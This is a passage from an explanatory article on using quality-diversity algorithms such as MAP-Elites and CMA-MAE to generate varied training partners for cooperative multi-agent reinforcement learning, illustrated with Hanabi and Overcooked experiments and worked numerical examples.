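# Quality-diversity algorithms for generating varied training partners in cooperative multi-agent learning

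## Why do agents that cooperate well with themselves fail with unfamiliar partners?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error to pursue a common goal. They usually train through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself until the team scores well. The resulting team can play a cooperative card game almost perfectly and still fail badly when an unfamiliar partner replaces one of its members, even if that partner comes from a second run of the same training program. One remedy is to have the agent practise with a varied set of artificial partners. Quality-diversity algorithms can produce such a set by searching for many competent solutions that behave differently.

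An agent, in this field, is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns everything it has observed so far into a probability for each possible action. At each time step $t$ the environment pays out a reward $r_t$, and all the agents share it, so none can gain at another's expense. Often each agent sees only part of the situation (partial observation) and has to infer the rest, in part from what its partner does. Training tries to raise the return $J$, the expected total of the rewards:

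$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because $J$ depends on both policies, a policy can only be scored with a particular partner, which causes most of the difficulty with unfamiliar partners.

### The two test games

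Most of the experiments use one of two games. In Hanabi, two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point per card added, up to 25. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing the third ends the game.

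Players have too few hints to identify every card outright. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) counts at most 29 hints in a game, for 25 cards that each have a colour and a rank. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If a partner points out a single red card, for example, they infer that it is probably playable.

Hanabi scores from different papers are not always comparable. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules and give zero to a team that loses all its lives, while *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) lets the team keep the points for the cards it had already played.

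The other game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen and can see all of it. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, scoop the soup into a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. At each step a cook moves one square in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever it is facing. Games in their experiments last 400 steps. The five standard kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks get in each other's way, and in Asymmetric Advantages each is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Coordination Ring they must travel round a loop without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a dish alone, and in Counter Circuit passing onions across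 the counter is more efficient than carrying them around it.

### How self-play creates conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this failure with a small game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Under self-play, a pair that happens to match on some lever is rewarded, pulls that lever more often, and soon pulls only that lever, scoring the full 1 point. But which of the nine full-value levers the pair settles on depends on the training run's random seed. Two agents from separate runs therefore match only about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11.

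The chosen lever is a convention, an arbitrary way of acting that works only if both partners follow it. The 0.9 lever stands out from the rest, so two players who reason alike could both choose it without agreeing beforehand. Agents trained by self-play avoid it because, with the partner they trained with, it gives the lowest reward of the ten.

Hanabi allows many more conventions, since almost any hint can come to mean almost any instruction. Hu and colleagues found one agent that used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from a separate training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

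Researchers measure how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners through cross-play, in which agents that trained separately play together. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the cross-play score for two agents as the average return over the two ways of assigning them to player positions. A large gap between the self-play and cross-play scores means that the agents rely on conventions their partners do not share.

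In an early and much-quoted experiment, Bard and colleagues trained a two-player Hanabi agent 50 separate times, kept the ten best, added one agent trained by a different algorithm, and played every pairing for 1,000 games. Canaan and colleagues report that the agents scored 20 to 22 points with copies of themselves (self-play) and 0 to 5 with one another (cross-play). Some of that drop probably reflects the scoring rule, because teams lost lives when they misread hints and scored zero if they ran out. The gap remained when Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a stronger method the following year. These agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

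A larger entropy bonus, which rewards agents during training for keeping their choices random, can nearly close the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained agents with a standard algorithm and varied the size of this bonus. With a small bonus, the agents scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a bonus five times larger, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. This worked less well in Yokai, a newer test game, where the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

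Agents from different runs of the same program can cooperate well with each other and still fail with other partners. One self-play agent that Hu and colleagues tested scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Twenty people from a board game club then each played one game with it, averaging 9.15 and losing all their lives in 85% of the games.

Self-play has worked well in chess, Go and poker, but Carroll and colleagues explain why it can fail when agents must cooperate. An agent trained against itself learns to plan for a near-perfect opponent, so it does better than predicted when a real opponent blunders. In a cooperative task, a partner who departs from the plan makes the result worse for both. In the study's simulated kitchens, self-play agents did far worse with a model trained on records of human play than with themselves. They also tended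 to do worse with real people than an agent trained alongside such a model, although that difference was less marked.

### Unfamiliar situations

Clashing conventions explain only some of these failures. A partner who moves a little differently, or leaves a plate on an unusual counter, can create a situation the agent never encountered in training. The agent may then do something useless, even though the right move doesn't depend on sharing a convention with its partner.

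*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) isolates this effect with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses. Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

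They then looked for the same effect in Overcooked. At intervals during training, they had ten agents play one another, saved every tenth state of those games, and started more self-play games from the saved states. The agents never trained with one another, so they could not form a shared convention. The average scores were as follows.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
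|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the five kitchens had no gap between self-play and cross-play scores to begin with. In the other three, training from varied starting points raised cross-play scores a great deal, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar states. Forced Coordination gives the strongest support for this. In Coordination Ring, the gap shrank only from 118 points to 71, so unfamiliar states are probably not the only cause there. Varied training partners could plausibly help with both unfamiliar states and unfamiliar conventions, since different partners follow different conventions and lead the agent into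 different situations.

### Training with a population of partners

A toy example shows what such a set can do. Two players each choose A or B for ten rounds and score 1 whenever they match. Suppose half of all partners always play A and the other half always play B. An agent that always plays A scores 10 with the first half and 0 with the second, an average of 5. Another agent opens with A and then copies its partner's previous move each round. It scores 10 with the A-players and 9 with the B-players, since it mismatches them only in the first round, and averages 9.5.

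Both agents score a perfect 10 in self-play, so self-play doesn't favor the one that copies. Practicing with a hundred partners who all play A wouldn't favor it either. Copying is an advantage only when the set of partners includes one who plays B.

Training with a population turns this into a recipe with two stages. Researchers first build a partner population, which is a set of $K$ policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. They then hold those policies fixed and train one new agent, the cooperator, to do as well as possible on average with partners drawn from the set. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, write the second stage as

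$$\phi^*=\arg\max_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\pi_\phi,\pi_k)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the cooperator's policy $\pi_\phi$. Everything else about the method depends on which partners go into the sum.

Because the formula is an average, a cooperator can neglect an awkward partner and lose little of its score. With 20 partners of similar worth, complete failure with one of them lowers the total by only 5%. The formula also covers only the partners in the population, while the cooperator is tested with held-out partners, which it never meets in training. Although the copying agent averaged 9.5 in training, it scores 0 with an agent that also copies but opens with B, because the two swap moves every round and never match.

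### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

This problem has two names, which originally meant different things. The older is ad hoc teamwork, which *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and a formal definition by Peter Stone and colleagues in 2010. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) restates that definition: the aim is an agent with the highest expected payoff when its task and teammates are drawn at random from a range of tasks and a pool of possible teammates. The teammates can be anyone, and the agent may study them as it plays.

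Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination in 2020 for a narrower case. Several designers know the same game and can agree on a training method, but they cannot compare the agents it produces. Those agents must cooperate well the first time they meet, with no time to adjust. In the lever game, the 0.9 lever is the right choice for an agent whose partner was trained by the same method, but it earns nothing with a teammate who always pulls the third full-value lever.

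Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, object that the narrow definition requires the parties to have identical knowledge of the task, which they rarely have outside games. They also observe that ad hoc teamwork means learning a best response (the policy that scores highest with a given partner) to a whole population. This is very nearly the formula above. Papers on partner populations now tend to use "zero-shot coordination" loosely, for cooperation with any unseen partner without further training or prior agreement. Teiletche and colleagues, for instance, apply the term to tests with hand-written partners.

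### Varied and competent partners

If the partners are all alike, the cooperator can get by with one narrow strategy and will meet few conventions besides its own. Variety alone is easy to get, because a program that acts at random differs from every sensible player. But in the A-or-B game, the cooperator's expected score with such a partner is 5 whatever it does, so it can learn nothing from the partner. (Random play was enough for Bob only because his game required no convention.) In Hanabi, a partner that throws away the team's lives would mostly teach the cooperator to expect bad play. Canaan and colleagues (2019) want a pool without near-identical agents or agents too weak to be worth playing with.

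Competence is hard to define because the usual measure, the self-play score, can misjudge an agent. Canaan and colleagues describe a player that never gives a hint until its partner has given one. Two such players would never exchange hints and so would do badly together, but either might do well with a partner that gives hints more readily.

Demanding the best possible score from every partner causes a different problem. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Partners trained purely for reward all cook onions, and a cooperator that has practised only with them spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. The tomato cook earns less reward but is still competent, and a useful population needs both cooks. A search that kept only the highest scorers would discard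 the tomato cook, so the search has to compare it with other tomato cooks.

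## How does a quality-diversity algorithm work?

A quality-diversity (QD) algorithm keeps the tomato cook because it compares each candidate only with others that behave in much the same way. It returns the best solution it has found for each type of behaviour, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns only the single best solution it can find.

### Objective, measures and archive

A candidate solution is a list of numbers, $\theta$. For an agent, these are usually the adjustable parameters of its policy. The objective $f(\theta)$ scores how well the solution performs, and higher is better. The measures $m_1(\theta),\dots,m_k(\theta)$ describe how the solution behaves, and a high value is no better than a low one. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, $f$ might be the return that a cook earns when paired with a copy of itself. The measures might be the share of its soups that contain tomato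 and the share of ingredients it passes across the counter instead of carrying them around.

Ideally, the search would find the highest-scoring solution for every possible combination of measures. There are infinitely many combinations, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, follow the usual simplification and divide the range of the measures into $M$ cells. The aim is then to find one solution $\theta_i$ for each cell so that the total score is as high as possible:

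$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\theta_i)\qquad\text{where } m(\theta_i)\text{ falls in cell } i$$

The grid of cells is the archive, and the best solution found so far for a cell is its elite. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution. The QD-score is the sum in the formula over the filled cells. Some papers divide it by $M$ to compare archives of different sizes.

In *Sample-Efficient Quality-Diversity by Cooperative Coevolution*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) count an empty cell as 0 and shift the objective so that it is never negative. Without this shift, filling a cell could lower the QD-score. In one of Fontaine and Nikolaidis's tests, which penalised some solutions heavily, an algorithm filled 4.48% of the cells and finished with a QD-score of −936.96, lower than the 0 an empty archive would have scored.

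The QD-score can also hide weak solutions. A total of 1,000 could come from ten elites that score 100 each or from a hundred that score 10 each, and the second archive would make a poor set of training partners. Papers therefore tend to report coverage and the best single score as well.

Every extra measure multiplies the number of cells. With ten divisions per measure, two measures give 100 cells and six give a million, so most archives use only a few measures.

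### MAP-Elites

The best-known QD algorithm is MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as a short loop:

1. Generate some random solutions, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its measures. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and use its elite as a parent.
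3. Make a changed copy of the parent. Mutation alters some of its numbers at random, and crossover combines parts of two parents.
4. Run the new solution in the task and record its score and measures.
5. Find the cell that matches those measures. If the cell is empty or its elite has a lower score, store the new solution there. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Go back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

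Mutating a list of numbers usually means adding a little random noise to each one: $\theta'=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a list of draws from a normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change.

The algorithm cannot target a particular cell, because nobody knows in advance which parameters produce which behaviour. It has to change a solution's parameters, run the result and use the observed behaviour to assign it to a cell. The new solution often belongs to a different cell from its parent, so progress on one type of behaviour can help with another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each worked on one cell.

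Some cells stay empty because the search fails to find solutions for them, and others because no such solution exists. In one of Fontaine and Nikolaidis's tests, a jointed arm has limited reach, so no algorithm can fill more than 80.24% of the archive. Coverage of 79% is therefore nearly perfect in that test.

MAP-Elites first appeared in work on damaged robots. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a robot an archive of different ways to move. When the robot was damaged, it tried a few very different ones until it found one that still worked, without having to diagnose the damage or plan for it in advance. For training partners, the whole archive is useful, and Canaan and colleagues later used MAP-Elites to build an archive of Hanabi players.

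### A worked example

Suppose the kitchen archive has four cells, divided by two lines at 0.5. One line separates cooks whose soups are mostly onion from those whose soups are mostly tomato. The other separates cooks who carry most ingredients round the counter from those who pass most of them across it. The search starts with two random candidates, then makes three more by mutation.

| Candidate | Parent | Score $f$ | Tomato share | Passing share | What happens | Coverage | QD-score |
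|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 40 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Fills onion/carry | 25% | 40 |
| 2 | none | 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Fills tomato/carry | 50% | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Replaces candidate 1 | 50% | 120 |
| 4 | 3 | 80 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Discarded | 50% | 120 |
| 5 | 2 | 60 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Fills tomato/pass | 75% | 180 |

The archive keeps candidate 2 and discards candidate 4, even though candidate 4 scores four times as much. Candidate 2 is kept because its cell was empty, while candidate 4 is discarded because its cell already held an elite with a higher score of 100.

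The archive ends with three different cooks and one empty cell, for cooks who make onion soup and pass ingredients across the counter. A search that kept only its two highest scorers would have dropped candidate 2 when candidate 3 arrived. It would then have had no parent for candidate 5, and would have ended with two cooks who make onion soup and carry most of their ingredients.

### Noisy scores

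Step 5 of the loop assumes that a solution gets the same score every time. But the score in a single game of Hanabi depends partly on the shuffle, so a mediocre agent can take over a cell after one lucky game. The archive then compares new agents with that lucky score, so better agents may fail to replace the mediocre one.

Suppose ten agents each average 50 points per game, with a standard deviation of 10. If they compete for the same cell based on one game each, the winner's recorded score will be about 65 on average. An agent that truly averages 60 would usually fail to beat that score in one game. If every agent played 100 games instead, the winner's recorded average would be about 51.5, and the better agent would almost certainly take the cell.

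That makes each test take a hundred times as much computation. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) compare more careful ways to use the extra games. An existing method, adaptive sampling, retests an elite whenever a newcomer competes for its place, and tests promising newcomers as many times as the elite. Their own archive-sampling method retests everything in the archive each round, which suits hardware that can run many games at once.

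The measures can be noisy too. If a cook's tomato share hovers around 0.5, its first game may put it in the wrong cell. Scores recorded during the search also tend to overstate how well the search did. Flageat and Cully therefore test each stored solution 512 more times and build a corrected archive from the median results before they calculate coverage and QD-score.

### Novelty search, multi-objective search and repeated training

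Novelty search, a predecessor of QD, ignores the score and rewards solutions only for behaving differently from those it has already found. It usually calculates novelty as the average distance in behavior to the most similar solutions. Ignoring the score can help when small improvements in it lead to a dead end. But if novelty search were used to generate training partners, it would also collect cooks who never serve a soup, as long as they behaved differently from one another. The first QD algorithms added competition between similar solutions to make the collection skilled as well as varied.

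Multi-objective search tries to raise several quantities at once and returns the best trade-offs between them, known as the Pareto front. It drops any solution that another one beats on every quantity. If the tomato share were a second objective, the search would drop a cook with a score of 50 and a tomato share of 0.5, because candidate 5 has 60 and 0.7. But a higher tomato share is just a different way to cook, so a quality-diversity algorithm doesn't treat it as an improvement. If its archive had a cell for cooks who use both ingredients equally, it would keep the first cook until the algorithm found a better one of the same type.

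A simpler approach is to repeat ordinary training with different random seeds. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained 32 policies this way for each of four simulated walking robots, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared the policies by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and calculated a Vendi Score for each group, which is roughly the number of distinct behaviours in it. The score is 1 if all the policies behave alike and rises towards the number of policies as they become more different. After the researchers removed the weakest policies, the four groups scored between 1.04 and 1.28.

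Different seeds can produce more variety in games that depend on conventions. In the lever game, they lead to nine different choices. But the researcher has no control over which differences appear, and in the kitchen where tomato soup takes longer, every seed leads to onion soup. A QD search gives the researcher that control through the choice of measures, but two cooks with the same measure values compete for one cell even if their conventions are incompatible.

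### CMA-ES

Mutation in MAP-Elites is equally likely to change a solution in any direction, even if only a few directions lead to improvement. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) learns which directions tend to lead to improvement, but it is an ordinary optimiser with no archive. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) is the standard tutorial.

CMA-ES keeps a current best guess and a cloud of likely candidates around it. Each round, it draws a batch of candidates from the cloud, tests them and ranks them by score. It then moves the centre of the cloud towards the highest-ranked candidates and stretches the cloud in the directions that have led to improvement. If good solutions lie along a narrow ridge, the cloud gradually becomes a long ellipse along it. The covariance matrix is the table of numbers that records the cloud's shape.

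CMA-ES uses only the ranking of its candidates, so changing the ranking criterion can turn it into a QD algorithm. CMA-ME (covariance matrix adaptation MAP-Elites) ranks candidates by how much they improve the archive. Those that fill an empty cell rank first, followed by those that improve most on the elite in their cell.

This ranking can make the search leave a good region too early. In an example from Fontaine and Nikolaidis, a candidate scores 99 and replaces an elite that scored 0.3, an improvement of 98.7. The next candidate scores 100 and lands in the same cell, but it improves on the new elite by only 1. The search therefore tends to move away, even though it has just found its best solution so far and might find better ones nearby.

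### CMA-MAE

Fontaine and Nikolaidis designed CMA-MAE (covariance matrix adaptation MAP-annealing) to stay in good regions for longer. Each cell has an acceptance threshold $t$, which starts at a low value. The search ranks a candidate by its improvement over the threshold, $f-t$, instead of its improvement over the elite. If $f$ is higher than $t$, the archive accepts the candidate and the threshold moves part of the way towards its score:

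$$t\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha f$$

The archive learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the threshold moves. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold starts at 0, and five candidates in a row score 100 in the same cell.

| Candidate | Threshold before | Improvement $f-t$ | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 93.75 |
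| 5 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 96.875 |

Under CMA-ME, the improvements would be 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. In CMA-MAE, the reward for staying in the cell fades gradually, which gives the search time to look for something better there. It fades much more slowly with the value of 0.01 that Fontaine and Nikolaidis use in their main experiments. At that value, it would take 69 such candidates to raise the threshold halfway to 100.

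A candidate can pass the threshold without beating the best solution in its cell. After the first row of the table, a candidate that scored 60 would replace the one that scored 100 and raise the threshold to 55. For their comparisons, Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore also keep the best solution found in each cell.

The thresholds also guide the search when every solution has the same score. Suppose all candidates score 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. After a cell accepts one candidate, its threshold is 5, so the next candidate counts as an improvement of 5. After it accepts three, its threshold is 8.75 and the next improvement is only 1.25. The search therefore moves towards the cells it has visited least. CMA-ME lacks this guidance because a candidate that only equals the score in a filled cell doesn't count as an improvement.

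If $\alpha$ is 0, the thresholds never change and the algorithm behaves like CMA-ES. If $\alpha$ is 1, each threshold becomes the latest accepted score and the algorithm behaves like CMA-ME. Values in between worked better in Fontaine and Nikolaidis's tests. On one artificial problem, coverage was 6% with $\alpha$ at 0, 83% at 0.01 and 44% at 1, while MAP-Elites reached 51%. The differences were much smaller for the jointed arm, where CMA-MAE reached 79% and MAP-Elites 74%.

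The best value of $\alpha$ depends on the number of cells in the archive. If each cell is split into four, each new cell receives about a quarter as many candidates, so its threshold has to move further each time. Fontaine and Nikolaidis adjust for this with the formula $\alpha_2=1-(1-\alpha_1)^r$, where $r$ is the ratio of the new number of cells to the old. With four times as many cells, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 becomes about 0.039.

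### Gradients for neural networks

Most modern agents are neural networks, which makes these searches much harder. A small policy network can have tens of thousands of adjustable weights, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) observes that random changes to these weights almost never produce rewarding behaviour. CMA-ES also becomes unwieldy, because its covariance matrix has a row and a column for every number in the solution. Fontaine and Nikolaidis left CMA-MAE out of a test with 9,216 numbers per solution, where the matrix would have had about 85 million entries.

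Gradients make the search more practical. A gradient gives the direction in which to change all the weights at once to raise some quantity fastest, and reinforcement learning can estimate one from recorded play. The PGA-ME algorithm keeps the MAP-Elites loop but makes half of its new solutions by random variation and the other half by following a gradient towards higher scores. That gradient comes from a critic, a second network that learns to predict how much reward will follow each action.

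The search can also use gradients of the measures, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021) proposed in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to agents in an algorithm called PPGA. To find out how to raise a measure, they train a copy of the agent briefly with that behaviour as its reward and record how the weights change. For the tomato share, the copy might earn a reward each time it adds a tomato. They then make new agents by combining the gradients in different proportions:

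$$\theta'=\theta+c_0\nabla f+c_1\nabla m_1+\dots+c_k\nabla m_k$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the score and $\nabla m_1$ is the gradient of the first measure. If $c_0$ is 1 and $c_1$ is −0.5, for example, the change should produce a cook that scores higher and uses less tomato. An algorithm related to CMA-ES searches for the coefficients that improve the archive most. With two measures, it searches over three numbers instead of tens of thousands of weights.

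Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues' own method, RePPO, goes further and drops the archive. It trains a small population directly and pushes similar policies apart. Its starting point is an objective from Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*:

$$S=\sum_{i} f_i-\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert m_i-m_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

The first part adds up the scores, and the second subtracts a penalty for each pair of policies with similar measures. The constant $\ell$ sets how close two policies' measures must be for the penalty to matter. If two policies each score 100 and have identical measures, the penalty is 100, so their combined total is 100, the same as for one policy alone. If their measures are far apart, the penalty is close to zero and the total is about 200. In practice, each policy trains with PPO on its normal reward plus a bonus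 for moving away from its closest neighbours.

Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues compared these methods on simulated robots. The table gives results for the two hardest robots, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant", after removing policies that scored far below the best. DCRL-ME is a successor to PGA-ME whose critic also accounts for the desired behaviour. Sep-CMA-MAE is a version of CMA-MAE that simplifies the covariance matrix and uses no gradients.

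| Method | Humanoid: mean score | Humanoid: Vendi Score | Ant: mean score | Ant: Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with 32 seeds | 6,744 | 1.28 | 3,683 | 1.10 |
| RePPO | 6,130 | 6.38 | 3,011 | 1.82 |
| PPGA | 6,298 | 2.99 | 752 | 1.16 |
| DCRL-ME | 4,263 | 3.27 | 1,174 | 2.69 |
| PGA-ME | 2,026 | 1.43 | none left | none left |
| Sep-CMA-MAE | none left | none left | none left | none left |

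The search without gradients found no competent policies for either robot, although it found some for two simpler robots. On the humanoid, RePPO's policies had a lower average score than PPO's but were much more varied. On the ant, DCRL-ME's policies were more varied than RePPO's but scored less than half as much. PPGA had about a third more simulated experience than the other methods. All these tests used single robots, so they show which methods can search large networks, but not which would produce the best training partners.

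Gradients help much less when rewards are rare, because the critic has little to learn from. In Bendib and colleagues' tests, PGA-ME matched the best methods on simple walking tasks but failed when a robot had to find its way through a maze or handle a cube. They had more success with a network that had already learned many behaviours from recorded data. A list of 50 numbers selects the network's behaviour, so they searched over those numbers instead of about 20,000 weights. But this search can find only behaviours the network already contains.

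Overcooked also gives a reward only when a cook delivers a soup, so a search that began with untrained cooks could face the same problem. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) start their Overcooked search from a trained agent and use an extended form of CMA-MAE to change only the last layer of its network.

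## How did MAP-Elites generate a population of Hanabi players?

Canaan and colleagues first built their Hanabi population to test agents rather than train them. They wanted a pool of held-out partners to evaluate how well any new agent plays with unfamiliar teammates. In 2019 they proposed generating such a pool with MAP-Elites instead of choosing its members by hand, and in 2020 they repeated the work with a better measure.

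### Secret and generated test pools

An agent's average score with unfamiliar partners depends heavily on which partners are chosen. Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle (2019), in *The 2018 Hanabi competition*, report on a contest in which each entry played with seven partners whose identities the organisers kept secret. The winner averaged 13.24 points, just ahead of an entry from Canaan's group with 12.85. But the winner's score ranged from 18.71 with its easiest partner to 3.48 with its hardest, which plays any card that has at least a 25% chance of being playable.

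The organisers kept the partners secret because entrants could otherwise have tuned their agents to those seven players and learned nothing about playing with strangers in general. Even so, in *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018) prepared for the contest by tuning agents to seven partners from the organisers' earlier research, and most of the secret partners came from that set.

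Secrecy also makes results hard to reproduce, because other researchers can't repeat the test until the organisers publish the partners. After that, a new agent's score is no longer comparable with those of entrants who didn't know the partners in advance.

Canaan and colleagues suggested in 2019 that researchers publish the program that generates the partners and rerun it whenever they need a new pool. Everyone would then know what sort of partner to expect, but not the particular players. For this to work, the players within a pool must differ, or a single strategy would suit them all. The pools must also differ from run to run, or a designer could generate one in advance and prepare a strategy for each player.

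In 2020, Canaan and colleagues added that the researcher would choose only the measures and the search method, which leaves less room for personal bias about what makes a good teammate. They also suggested training agents with a generated pool when the test pool is secret.

Some researchers still keep their pools of test partners secret. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained test partners on records of more than 100,000 human games and host the partners on their own server. Each entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. This keeps results comparable for as long as the server runs, but outsiders can't examine the partners.

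### Players made of rules

Each player in the MAP-Elites population is an ordered list of 15 rules. A rule looks at the state of the game and returns either a legal move or nothing. On its turn, the player goes down the list and makes the first move that a rule returns. One of the lists that Canaan's group evolved in 2018 has nine rules:

1. If the team has more than one life left, play a card that is at least 80% likely to be playable.
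2. If the team has more than one life left, play a card that is at least 60% likely to be playable.
3. Give a hint about a playable card in another player's hand.
4. Play a card that is certain to be playable.
5. Discard a card that is at least 40% likely to be useless.
6. Discard a card that no hint has identified.
7. Discard the oldest card.
8. Give a hint about a card that another player can safely discard.
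9. Give a random hint.

With two or three lives left, this player takes moderate risks. On its last life, it skips the first two rules, so it gives useful hints when it can and plays only cards it is sure of. It reaches rules 8 and 9 only when the team has all eight hint tokens, because the game then forbids discarding. The first rule is redundant, since any card that passes it also passes the second.

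A few of the 2018 rules go beyond the literal meaning of a hint. One, in effect a small convention, is to play a card that a partner has just pointed out, assuming the partner had a reason to mention it. Some version of this rule came first in 24 of the 30 best lists that Canaan and colleagues evolved for play with copies of the same agent. It came first in only 13 of the 30 best lists for play with mixed partners, some of whom hinted at random.

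For the MAP-Elites work, the group built each player as a list of 15 rules from a library of 135. They chose 15 because their earlier players had rarely used more than ten different rules. This allows $135^{15}$ lists, or about $9\times10^{31}$, although many of these produce identical play. For example, repeating a rule never has any effect, and "discard a random card" has no effect after "discard your oldest card".

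### Settings for the search

MAP-Elites began with 10,000 random lists of 15 rules, then bred new lists from the elites. Half the time it used crossover, which filled each position with the rule from one of two parents, chosen at random. Mutation gave each rule a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one from the library, which changed about 1.5 rules per list.

Each new player then played 100 two-player games with a copy of itself, which gave its score and its measures. If its cell already had an elite, the elite played another 100 games before the comparison, to guard against lucky scores. A full run tested a million players, which took up to 200 million games. Afterwards, each surviving elite played 1,000 more games to produce the scores reported in the papers.

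### Communicativeness, risk aversion and information per play

Both archives use communicativeness as one of their two measures. This is the fraction of turns on which a player gives a hint, counting only turns when a hint token is available.

The other measure used in 2019 was risk aversion, the average probability that a card is playable when the player decides to play it. The calculation uses the cards the player can see and the literal content of hints, but not any inferences about a partner's intentions. A player with a value of 1 plays only cards that are certain to be playable, while a player with a value of 0 plays only cards it knows are unplayable, so it never scores a point itself.

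A partner can't calculate this probability during a game. Suppose Alice has a card that she knows is a 1, and the team has played the 1 of every colour except blue. Nobody has discarded a 1, so 11 of the 15 are left, and three of those are blue. If Alice sees no 1s in Bob's hand, her card has a 27% chance (3 in 11) of being playable. If she sees two blue 1s there, the chance is 11% (1 in 9). If she sees two red 1s, it is 33% (3 in 9). Bob can't see his own hand, so he doesn't know which of these probabilities applies.

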